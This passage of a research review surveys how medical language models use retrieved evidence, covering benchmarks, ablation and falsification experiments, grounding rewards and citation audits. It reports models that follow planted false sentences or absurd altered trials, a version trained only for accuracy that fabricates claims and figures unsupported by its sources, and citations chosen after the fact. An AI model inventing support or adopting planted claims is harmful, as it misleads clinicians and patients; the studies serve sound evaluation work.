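The team then tried to fix both problems. To find more of the necessary evidence, they had each model answer the question without retrieval and used that answer, with its reasoning, as the search query. To filter out irrelevant passages, they trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the annotators' judgments. If the filter removed every passage, the model answered without any.

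They tested nine models on 2,374 new multiple-choice questions from five public benchmarks. The table gives each model's average accuracy across the five benchmarks, ordered by score without retrieval.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
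| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

Ordinary retrieval lowered the scores of six of the nine models. All nine scored higher with improved retrieval than with ordinary retrieval, but the two strongest did best with no retrieval. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.9). Improved retrieval lowered it by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. On 1,278 published case challenges from the JAMA journals, GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% without retrieval, 80.4% with ordinary retrieval and 84.4% with improved retrieval.

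Kim and colleagues suggest that stronger models already contain most of the information in common medical libraries, so retrieved passages add little and irrelevant ones can still cause errors. This explanation fits the results, although the nine models differ in much more than medical knowledge. The filter may also have helped the strongest models partly by giving them fewer passages, or none.

The effect of retrieval varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Ordinary retrieval raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 9.2 points on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, but lowered it by 3.6 points on MedQA, a set based on the US licensing exam.

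With the improved search, the model's first guess determines which evidence it sees, so its prior can affect the answer through the retrieved evidence as well as directly. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection, but the model first guessed parvovirus B19. The search therefore targeted parvovirus and did not return the evidence for ehrlichiosis. When a system searches this way, a passage may agree with the answer because the model chose that answer before searching.

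The score without retrieval depends heavily on how researchers run the test. Kim and colleagues measured 52.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues reported 80.8% for the same model on a different sample from the same benchmark. On MedQA, the figures were 67.2% and 83.8%. Differences in prompts or scoring may explain these gaps, which are larger than any effect of retrieval that either team found on the two benchmarks. A weak baseline leaves more errors for retrieval to correct, so a large gain may partly reflect a poor baseline prompt.

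### When the library contains the answer

Retrieval helped much more in Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues' *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026). The team, from German university hospitals, wrote 50 questions based on the German guideline for oral cancer. Five models answered them with and without passages from that guideline, the only document in the library. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from a different developer, graded each answer from 1 to 5 against the guideline's own answer.

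Retrieval raised the average grade by 0.64 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). The share of answers that contained an invented detail or a claim contradicting the guideline or established knowledge fell from 42% to 4%. For GPT-5, the strongest of the five models without retrieval, this share fell from 28% to 4%.

Two features of the test help explain why its results differ from Kim and colleagues'. The search found the right part of the guideline 92% of the time, and many questions were hard to answer from general medical knowledge. For example, 17 of the 50 asked how strongly the guideline recommends something or how good the evidence for it is. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that a model will naturally do better on questions about a guideline when it is given the guideline. Their estimate applies when the library contains the answer and the search can find it, as might be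 true of a hospital's own protocols. Kim and colleagues' estimate is closer to what happens when a system searches the whole medical literature.

With retrieval, the average grade rose by 0.94 points for Mistral Small 3.2 but by only 0.36 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.30 for GPT-5, and the last two gains could be chance. Part of the difference arises because grades cannot exceed 5. DeepSeek started at 4.08, so it could gain at most 0.92 points, and it gained 39% of that. Mistral started at 3.40 and gained 59% of what was possible. On 25 further questions from the same guideline, DeepSeek started lower, at 3.68, and both it and Mistral gained 1.24 points. A model's gain therefore seems to depend on whether it already knows the answers to the particular questions, and even a generally strong model can gain a lot.

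The grades may be biased. Three surgeons also rated the answers with the citations removed, but 98.5% of the time they could still tell which answers had used the guideline, so they may have rated those answers higher because they expected them to be better. The AI grader closely matched the surgeons, so it may share this bias. For this reason, Vollmer and colleagues put most weight on measures computed from the search logs, such as the share of citations that matched a retrieved passage, which rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%. As they point out, though, a model without passages can't score above zero on this measure. The rise therefore shows that readers can check the answers, but not that the answers are more accurate.

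Retrieval also shortened the answers, from an average of 484 words to 264. When the team adjusted for length, the gain in the average grade fell from 0.64 points to 0.48. Since retrieval caused the shortening, the unadjusted gain is the better estimate of its total effect. The adjustment is an attempt to exclude any part of that effect that came through length.

### Specialist tools against general models

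Two large comparisons in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether a specialist product such as OpenEvidence gives better answers than a general chatbot.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which belongs to a widely used clinical reference service. A team at New York University released the study as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2026. The scores here come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On US licensing exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that grades health conversations against physicians' criteria, GPT scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

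The general models also did better on questions from practising physicians. On these questions, the specialist tools performed about as well as Google Search's AI Overview, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the published paper.

One reviewer of the study's first version wrote that its design, evaluation and conclusions had fundamental flaws, but accepted that the basic observation might be right (the journal's *Peer Review File*, 2026). After publication, Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati argued in a reply in the same journal that limited benchmarks constrained the study's conclusions.

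Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to 620 questions in the physicians' own specialties. The physicians did not know which system wrote each answer. They favored OpenEvidence's answer for accuracy 25 percentage points more often than they favored its rival's, and for source quality 39 points more often.

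Feng and colleagues took their questions from OpenEvidence's users during one week in June 2026. They report that Vishwanath and colleagues took the physicians' questions from an institution's ChatGPT service and had 12 physicians at one institution grade the answers. So in each study, the kind of tool that the real clinical questions came from did better on them. Clinicians may well take different questions to different tools.

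Both teams also used HealthBench, so the source of the questions can't fully explain the different results. OpenEvidence scored far below GPT on HealthBench in one study, yet physicians in the other preferred OpenEvidence's answers to a sample of HealthBench questions. The first study scored each answer against fixed criteria, while the second asked specialists to choose between two answers. The model versions may also have differed. Length also affected the physicians' choices. Every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its pairs.

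Feng and colleagues work at universities and say they have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and collected the data. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of those who completed it had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's advantage was smaller among the rest.

Neither study can isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products also differ in their underlying model, instructions, document collection and style of answer. In Feng and colleagues' study, the general models could search the web, so all four systems had access to retrieved evidence. Similarly, *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that models with extra medical training did no better than several general models, but notes that the models also differed in design and scale, so the result doesn't show that the medical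 training was useless.

The oral cancer study shows that comparing different products can overstate the effect of retrieval. An AI grader gave a score of 4.58 to a custom version of ChatGPT that combined GPT-5 with the guideline. Four other models without the guideline averaged 3.66, which is 0.92 points lower. GPT-5 scored 4.18 without the guideline, so 0.52 points of that gap came from using a better model. At most 0.40 came from the guideline, and that figure includes any effect of the custom version's other settings.

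### What benchmark questions leave out

Developers may have trained their models on public test questions. A model that memorised a question will probably answer it correctly with or without retrieval, which makes retrieval look less useful than it would be on new questions. Retrieval can look more useful than it would be on new questions if the library contains a copy of the test question and its answer, because the model can find the answer there.

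Kim and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised any of the questions. They gave the models the beginning of a question to see if the models could reproduce the rest, and hid one of the wrong options to see if the models could fill it in exactly. They found few memorised questions, and removing them barely changed the results. But these checks detect only word-for-word memorisation. A model could have learned the answer from a website that discussed the question in other words.

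High scores create a different problem, because the test can then reveal harm from retrieval but almost no benefit. Gemini answered 97.4% of licensing exam questions correctly, so retrieval could correct only the other 2.6%, but it could make the model get any of the rest wrong. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ten systems scored similarly high on questions about guidelines, answering between 311 and 318 of 319 correctly.

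The same systems did far worse when they had to apply that kind of knowledge to patients. Zhao and colleagues gave them 365 real laboratory reports without saying what the clinical problem was, and the systems earned between 18% and 45% of the available points. They usually spotted the relevant abnormalities but earned only 17% of the points for matching them to the right evidence. This figure is low partly because a full answer had to name a source, which the prompt did not ask for. Even so, a model with a near-perfect score on guideline questions may still benefit from evidence about a particular patient. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether adding retrieval to the general models would help.

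Rankings also changed with the task. OpenEvidence came seventh of the ten systems on short written cases and first on the laboratory reports. These ranks may not hold elsewhere, because all the material was in Chinese and the team used OpenEvidence through its website but most of the other systems through programming interfaces.

Exam questions are a poor sample of clinical work in other ways. An exam writer selects the relevant facts, includes a correct option and usually tests knowledge that has been in textbooks for years. Kim and colleagues note that retrieval is most useful when the model could not have learned the information in training, as with a new guideline, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's record. The benchmarks they used rarely include such questions.

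They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on 2,019 hospital dermatology consultations, asking it to suggest diagnoses from a doctor's notes without giving it any options. With ordinary retrieval, its first suggestion matched a recorded diagnosis 8.2 points more often, although ordinary retrieval had slightly lowered the same model's score on the JAMA cases. Improved retrieval raised the gain to 10.5 points. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, ordinary retrieval made little difference, and improved retrieval added 5.3 points.

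A better score may not reflect what matters most to a patient. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. In Kim and colleagues' study, dermatologists reviewed the model's suggestions for 40 of the consultations without knowing how it had produced them. They judged 37% of its top three suggestions appropriate without retrieval and 47% with improved retrieval, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. In each condition, the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases.

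## Experiments that remove, replace or falsify the evidence

The benchmark comparisons switch the whole retrieval setup on or off, so they can't show whether a passage's content affects the answer. Researchers can test this more directly by changing only the evidence. Ablation removes the evidence or replaces it with irrelevant text, while a counterfactual edit changes its content. Results from the two methods seem to conflict. In some experiments models hardly need their evidence, while in others they treat mustard gas as a medicine because a trial in the prompt presents it as one.

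### What removal and falsification can each show

In the metformin case, a researcher would run the question several times with the guideline passage in the prompt, then delete the passage and run the question again (an ablation). Deleting the passage also leaves the model with less text and nothing to cite, so she would then run the question with an irrelevant passage about asthma inhalers, matched in length and format. Comparing the answers given with the guideline to those given with this control isolates the effect of the guideline's content.

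For a counterfactual edit, she changes the limit from 1,000 mg to 500 mg everywhere it appears in the retrieved passages and changes nothing else. She decides beforehand that an answer of 500 mg will count as following the edit. Rewording the passage while keeping the 1,000 mg limit is a good control, because any change in the answer then comes from the wording or from random variation.

The table shows how three imaginary systems would answer. All of them give the same dose with the original passage.

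| Passage in the prompt | Uses memory only | Uses the passage, with memory as a fallback | Uses the passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg |
| None | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg | No reliable answer |
| Irrelevant | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg | No reliable answer |
| Limit changed to 500 mg | 1,000 mg | 500 mg | 500 mg |

Ablation identifies the system that can't answer without the passage, and editing the passage distinguishes the other two. Editing can't show whether a system that follows the passage could also have answered without it, so a researcher needs both tests.

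Even together, the two tests leave some doubt about whether the passage caused the original answer. The edit creates a disagreement between the passage and the model's memory. A system might answer from memory and use the passage only when the two disagree. It would then answer 500 mg after the edit, even though the passage had played no part in its original answer.

### Training a model to depend on its evidence

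How developers train a model can change how much it depends on what it retrieves. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that searched guidelines, a knowledge graph and PubMed before answering. All three learned to imitate worked examples from larger models, and the imitation-only version had no further training. The other two also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and the training shifts it towards the attempts that earn the most reward. The accuracy-trained version's reward depended on whether its answer was correct. The grounding-trained version's reward also depended on whether the retrieved text supported its claims.

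The reward for the grounding-trained version was

R = A × G + 0.5F + 0.2V − 0.1C

A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. G and F depend on a separate model's estimate of the probability that each claim in the explanation follows from the text it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate G is 1 and F is the average score. If any claim scores lower or has no citation, G is 0 and F is −0.5. V is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and C is the number of searches divided by eight, capped at 1.

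Suppose the model makes four searches, all relevant, and every claim scores 0.9. A correct answer earns 1 + 0.45 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 1.6. If one claim drops to 0.6, the gate closes and the same correct answer earns −0.25 + 0.2 − 0.05 = −0.1. A wrong answer with every claim supported earns 0.6, which is more than a correct answer with one unsupported claim.

Chen and colleagues then tested the three versions with their normal evidence, with text retrieved for other questions, and with a notice that the search had found nothing relevant. They also had GPT-5.5 check the claims in each version's explanations. The last column gives what they call the fabrication rate, the share of claims that had no citation or whose cited text did not support them.

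| Version | Normal evidence | Irrelevant evidence | Nothing found | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-only | 69.64% | 61.25% | 57.88% | 16.5% |
| Accuracy-trained | 74.56% | 69.38% | 67.75% | 31.8% |
| Grounding-trained | 75.12% | 58.50% | 54.63% | 4.7% |

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by 5 points and nearly doubled the fabrication rate. A claim counted as fabricated can be true, but some were false. In one example, the accuracy-trained version correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin for a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. It added that empagliflozin had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial, a figure absent from its retrieved text. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The grounding-trained version looked up the trial and correctly gave 38% as the reduction in cardiovascular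 deaths.

Irrelevant evidence lowered the accuracy-trained version's score by 5.18 points and the grounding-trained version's by 16.62. All three versions did slightly worse with the notice than with irrelevant text, so distraction is unlikely to explain the drops. The exact sizes of the drops are less certain. Chen and colleagues describe this as a test on 800 questions, but the scores with normal evidence are identical to the averages on the full benchmarks, which contain about 7,000 questions. If the baselines came from different questions, that could explain part of each drop. The comparison between versions doesn't depend on the baselines. With irrelevant evidence, the accuracy-trained version scored 11 points higher than the grounding-trained one.

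Chen and colleagues conclude that the accuracy-trained version largely ignores its evidence. Its small drop is equally consistent with a system that uses the evidence but can also answer well without it, and the experiment did not include falsified evidence, which could have distinguished the two. The result for the grounding-trained version is easier to interpret, because many of its correct answers did need the retrieved content. Its reward checked only citation support, and Chen and colleagues note that their method cannot enforce causal influence. Even so, training the model to make supported claims seems to have made its answers depend more on the evidence.

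This dependence lowers accuracy when a search finds nothing. In that case, the grounding-trained version was right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for the accuracy-trained version. A hospital might prefer the grounding-trained version if its search is reliable, and the accuracy-trained version if its search often misses the relevant guideline.

### Both tests on the same abstracts

*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, the study of 250 cancer trials by Windisch and colleagues, used both removal and falsification. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 often classified a trial correctly from its title alone. When the abstract was changed to report the opposite result, the same models nearly always followed it. The abstract could therefore determine the answer even for trials that a model could classify correctly from the title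 or from memory.

Windisch and colleagues made small, plausible edits. They changed the results and conclusions in every abstract, but only 13 titles and 4 methods sections needed changes. To help the models recall the real paper, they also added its digital object identifier to the falsified abstract. With it, GPT-5.2 still followed the falsified result 99% of the time, while Gemini's rate fell from 98% to 97% and Claude's from 96% to 95%. An identifier is a weak reminder, though, since the models had done only slightly better than chance when given only the identifier.

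### Trials of toasters and mustard gas

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how absurd the evidence could become before models stopped following it. They took 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, each with the randomised trials that a systematic review had used to answer it. They then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the trials with one of four things:

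- a nonsense word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment for something else, such as penicillin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

The trials' methods and results stayed the same. GPT-5-mini made the replacements but refused three of the poison cases, leaving 809 altered records. Mo and colleagues call the collection MedCounterFact.

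They tested nine models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, three Llama models, two versions of OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, which has extra medical training. They gave each model four kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question with the trials, the trials with an instruction to be sceptical, and the trials with an instruction to act as an experienced clinician and reviewer. The model could answer that the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or that this was uncertain.

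The main measure, evidence adherence, is the share of answers that match the experts' answer about the real treatment. When mustard gas replaces that treatment in a trial, a model has to read the results as though mustard gas were an ordinary treatment to match the experts. The measure also depends on reading skill, because a model that accepts the trial but misreads its results counts as not adhering.

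Without the trials, the models were more often uncertain about the altered treatments and matched the experts less often. With the trials, their answers were much the same for altered treatments as for real ones. The expert instruction made no difference. The sceptical instruction made "uncertain" answers more common, but they mostly remained below 40% of the total. Even with that instruction, each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was at most 13 percentage points higher for altered treatments than for real ones. Larger models and those trained to reason were no more cautious. In a random sample of 1,600 responses, an automated check found no refusals.

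Mo and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for signs of doubt in the models' written reasoning. The models rarely wrote outright that a treatment made no sense, and almost never did so once they had the trials. More often they explained the problem away. One response suggested that a SIM card might be "a type of flat, possibly absorbable or minimal space-occupying material". Without the trials, the share of responses about everyday objects that contained such indirect doubt was often above 80%, but it dropped sharply when the trials were present. For poisons, up to 80% of responses written with the trials showed no doubt at all. The absence of written doubt doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the problem internally, since written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer.

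Mo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish 50 treatments from 50 everyday objects using Qwen2.5-7B's internal representation of each word. They then applied it to each mention of "toaster" in an altered trial. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labelled "toaster" a treatment. This did not happen when they scattered the word through random sentences from other trials, so medical text alone was not enough to cause this.

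They interpret this as a rapid loss of the model's original knowledge about toasters. A less alarming interpretation is that the model had inferred from the text, as a human reader would, that "toaster" was the name of the treatment in this trial. The classifier can't distinguish between these explanations, and the test covered only one word in one small model.

### One false sentence beside a medical question

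In MedCounterFact, the question refers to the altered trials. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a false statement to ordinary medical questions. The benchmark has 10,932 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a sentence supporting each wrong option, for instance by changing a numerical threshold or inventing an exception to a rule. Some sentences cited a guideline or hospital document, some quoted a patient, and the rest had no stated source.

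Across 11 model configurations, a single false sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models abandoned 51.5% of their previously correct answers, in most cases for the option that the false sentence supported. Claims attributed to a guideline or other authority overturned more of the correct answers (69.5%). This matters for retrieval because a search for clinical evidence returns mostly text that carries such authority.

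The models did much better when the prompt included a true statement for the correct option along with a false one for each of the others. Average accuracy was then 70.5%, almost the same as with no added statements. The models still lost 18.7% of the answers they had got right before, although the stronger commercial models lost under 10%. A false passage may therefore do less harm if the model also receives a correct one, which cannot happen in a system that gives it only one passage.

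Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. In about one in six of 89 reviews of the benchmark's questions, clinicians, clinical students and researchers did not confirm that the original answer was still correct after the false sentence was added. Random variation between runs could also account for some changes, because an answer that was right by luck the first time may be wrong the second time even if the prompt stays the same. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a 33-point fall in accuracy.

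### Conflicts that nobody planted

Ordinary searches also return text that disagrees with what a model has learned. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined such conflicts in GPT-4.1 in *Not All Citations Are Equal*, a paper from the ACL language-processing conference. The model answered medical exam questions and decided when to search. An automated process split the retrieved text and the model's reasoning into single facts. It then hid part of each fact and asked the model to fill the gap, to find out what the model would have said from memory.

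When memory and the retrieved text agreed, the reasoning followed memory for 89% of facts and the retrieved text for 73%. These figures add up to more than 100% because a fact can match both sources. When the two disagreed, the reasoning followed the retrieved text for 56% of facts and memory for 16%.

These conflicts are closer to normal use than a trial of toasters, but Gao and colleagues did not create them, so the comparison is observational. The conflicts may occur mostly on topics where the model's own knowledge is weak and relying on the search is sensible. The percentages also depend on how a language model identified facts and classified which source the reasoning followed.

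Gao and colleagues also removed passages selectively. They asked seven models 100 questions, 20 times each, and counted how often the correct answers cited each passage. Then they repeated the questions with only the more frequently cited half of the passages, with the other half, and with none. All seven models were most accurate with the frequently cited half, scoring 3 to 9 points higher than with the other half. The number of passages was similar in both conditions, so the difference in accuracy was probably due to their content.

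Gao and colleagues chose the frequently cited half of the passages using the correct answers to the same questions, which a working system would not have, so that half represents the best a filter could do. Six of the seven models did worse with all the passages than with none, though the difference was tiny for two of them. GPT-4.1 scored 47.7% with all the passages, 48.6% with the frequently cited half and 48.55% with none, so for this model even ideal filtering was barely better than answering from memory.

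### Changing the numbers in a patient's record

Structured evidence allows more precise edits, because a researcher can change one number and leave the rest of the record alone. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, October 2026) used the records of 1,000 intensive-care patients who later went on a ventilator and 1,000 similar patients who did not. At up to four points in the first day, a model received measurements such as breathing rate and blood oxygen and estimated the patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours.

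A model that follows a patient over time may also be given its own earlier estimate. Zeng and Zhang kept the current measurements fixed and told the model, Qwen3-8B, that its previous estimate had been 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising this figure from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 25.7 to 26.6). When they repeated the experiment with different patients and a different outcome, the need for drugs to support blood pressure, the shift was 24.5 points.

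The earlier estimate is text in the prompt, so this experiment doesn't measure the influence of the model's parametric knowledge. It shows that a number without new evidence can substantially change how a model assesses a patient. Someone who relied entirely on the earlier figure would shift by 80 points, and someone who ignored it would not shift at all. Some influence is reasonable, because a genuine earlier estimate could summarise information that the current record lacks. But the figure may be wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.33 when an extreme earlier figure pointed towards the patient's eventual outcome and 0.59 when it pointed away from it.

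In the reverse test, Zeng and Zhang kept the model's earlier estimate fixed and changed the new measurements. In the mildest deterioration, the patient took four more breaths per minute, blood oxygen was 2 points lower and the oxygen supply was 1 litre a minute higher. This raised the estimated risk by 16.4 points, and the most severe deterioration raised it by 45.2. Improvements of matching size lowered it by only 11.7 and 25.6 points.

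Two controls served the same purpose as an irrelevant passage. The estimate did not change when the prompt stated that there were no new measurements, and it moved by an average of 0.7 points when the prompt repeated the old ones. The model was therefore responding to the content of the measurements, not just to extra text.

Zeng and Zhang ran the controlled tests only on Qwen3-8B, a small model that predicted poorly. Given one patient who would soon need a ventilator and one who would not, it assigned the higher risk to the right patient only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that can extract more from the measurements might rely less on an earlier assessment. In a simpler comparison, Zeng and Zhang gave each of eight models, of up to 32 billion parameters, its own genuine earlier assessments, and average error rose in all eight, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Warning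 Qwen3-8B that the earlier assessment might be wrong slightly reduced the assessment's influence but did not make the estimates more accurate.

### Why some models seem to ignore evidence and others accept anything

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing removal with falsification. Chen and colleagues' accuracy-trained version seems to ignore evidence because it does well when the evidence is removed. In MedCounterFact, which falsified the evidence, the models' answers followed whatever the trials reported, so they seem to accept anything. A single model could do well without evidence and still follow false evidence, and the models in Windisch and colleagues' study came close to this. Chen and colleagues' ablation doesn't show whether the accuracy-trained version would also have followed falsified evidence, however absurd.

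Training explains some of the remaining difference. Chen and colleagues' three versions started from the same model and had access to the same documents, so the difference in how much their answers depended on the evidence must come mainly from the rewards used in training. Commercial developers rarely publish their rewards in this detail, so a hospital can't tell from a product's description how much its answers will depend on what it retrieves.

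How often a model follows false evidence probably also depends on the task. Commercial models asked what a trial had found followed a falsified abstract almost every time. In a later test on MedMisBench questions, GPT-5.4 was asked which answer was medically correct and adopted a fabricated claim about 21% of the time. The models and the edits also differed between these studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

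These experiments give little sign that a strong prior protects a model from false evidence. In MedCounterFact, models followed the trials about as readily for heroin, whose dangers must have appeared often in their training data, as for "blirbex", which can't have appeared there at all. This may be because the fact that heroin is dangerous doesn't reveal what a particular trial reported. In MedMisBench, models changed about half of the answers they had first got right. Most of these experiments recorded only one answer per question in each condition, so they can't distinguish a dose that a model would give in every run from one it would give in six runs out of ten. Running each question many times before editing the evidence would show whether answers that a model gives more consistently are harder to overturn.

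### Do absurd edits measure obedience?

A critic could say that we can learn nothing about ordinary use from MedCounterFact, because no search will return a randomised trial of bowling balls. On this view, someone who asks what "these studies" show about bowling balls has set up a pretence, and a model that accepts the premise is doing what a student would do in a logic exercise. Mo and colleagues partly agree, saying that it is generally desirable for models to stick to the text provided, but unclear where the limit should be.

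The objection is stronger against MedCounterFact than against the other experiments. MedMisBench asked for the correct medical answer, and reviewers judged about four in five of its false sentences clinically plausible. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 favoured retrieved text in conflicts that nobody had staged. In Zeng and Zhang's study, changes as small as those in a normal hospital day moved the estimate in the right direction, and larger changes moved it further. If the models were only playing along with the researchers, these results would have no obvious explanation.

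A subtler version of the objection is that a model may adopt a claim because the prompt asserts it, without giving any weight to the evidence for it. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested this on 8,627 of the MedMisBench questions. They presented each question with a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and separately with a bare assertion that the same option was correct.

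| Model | Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

All three models followed the assertion more often than the evidence. For GPT-5.4, the effect depended heavily on the apparent source. An assertion from an authority made it choose the wrong option 71 points more often than with no added sentence, while the same kind of assertion from a patient added only 4 points, so the model was not obeying every statement in its prompt.

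This weakens the usual interpretation of a counterfactual edit. If changing a guideline's limit to 500 mg changes the answer to 500 mg, the passage had a causal effect. But the answer may not have depended on the guideline's reasons or on whether they apply to this patient, and a sentence stating "the answer is 500 mg" might have had a larger effect. To test whether the clinical content matters, a researcher could include that bare sentence as a further control. She could also edit the reasons and keep the recommendation, for example by changing the range of kidney function the limit applies to so that it excludes the patient.

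These studies tested older models than their publication dates suggest. Zeng and Zhang published in October 2026 but ran their controlled tests on Qwen3-8B, and Gao and colleagues studied GPT-4.1. The newest commercial models whose answers these experiments tested are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which Zhou and colleagues had tested by June 2026. Rates measured on them may not hold for the models clinicians use at the end of the year. Models that perform better in general are also not necessarily harder to mislead. In MedMisBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the original questions (83.5% to 81.3%), but a single false sentence overturned 65% of its correct answers, compared with 36% of GPT-5.4's.

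## Tracing an answer to particular passages

Changing the retrieved evidence as a whole can show that it affects an answer. But a physician reading a cited answer wants to know whether the specific passage cited produced the claim beside it. Most research on medical citations has checked only whether the passage supports the claim.

### Audits of citation support

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Their audit, SourceCheckup, follows the procedure in their 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* GPT-4 wrote each question from a medical web page, split the tested model's reply into single statements and compared every statement with every source the reply cited. A statement passed if any of those sources contained the necessary information.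 GPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three doctors in 88% of 284 sampled comparisons.

Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of replies had at least one statement that none of their sources supported. GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30% of its statements were still unsupported, and nearly half of its replies had at least one unsupported statement.

Newer models still make this kind of error. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real papers in answers that GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 gave to biomedical research questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. The other 15.9% of citations were to the wrong paper, though a second AI grader put this figure at 10.6%.

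*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter task. It gave 14 models sections of four American heart and diabetes guidelines and told them to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation that supported it. GPT-4o-mini had written the 222 questions from the same guidelines, so the guidelines contained the answers. Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The share of fully supported claims was 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5 mini, the highest of any model.

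Most of the shortfall came from details in the answers that the quotations lacked. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised a pregnant woman to take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose, not the week. Zhang and colleagues had another model search the guideline sections for the missing details. This raised the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support to 85.1%, and they conclude that many claims are grounded in what the models read. But starting aspirin at 12 weeks is standard advice that a model could also have learned in training, so finding it in the guideline doesn't show that the model took it from there.

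All these audits compare a claim with a source, so they would give the same result if a person had written the claim from memory and looked up a reference afterwards.

### How a model chooses what to cite

Wallat and colleagues designed an experiment to detect post-rationalisation without looking inside the model. They reasoned that if a citation reflects where a statement came from, adding an irrelevant document should not change the citation.

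Researchers first had Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, answer real users' questions from Wikipedia passages and cite its sources. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it without any context into a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers, and the researchers counted how often the model cited the doctored document for it.

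The rate was 12% (116 of 936) for a random document, 57% for one that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for one that it had cited for something else. The "up to 57%" in the paper's abstract is therefore the rate for doctored documents that already looked relevant. The experiment did not measure what share of ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

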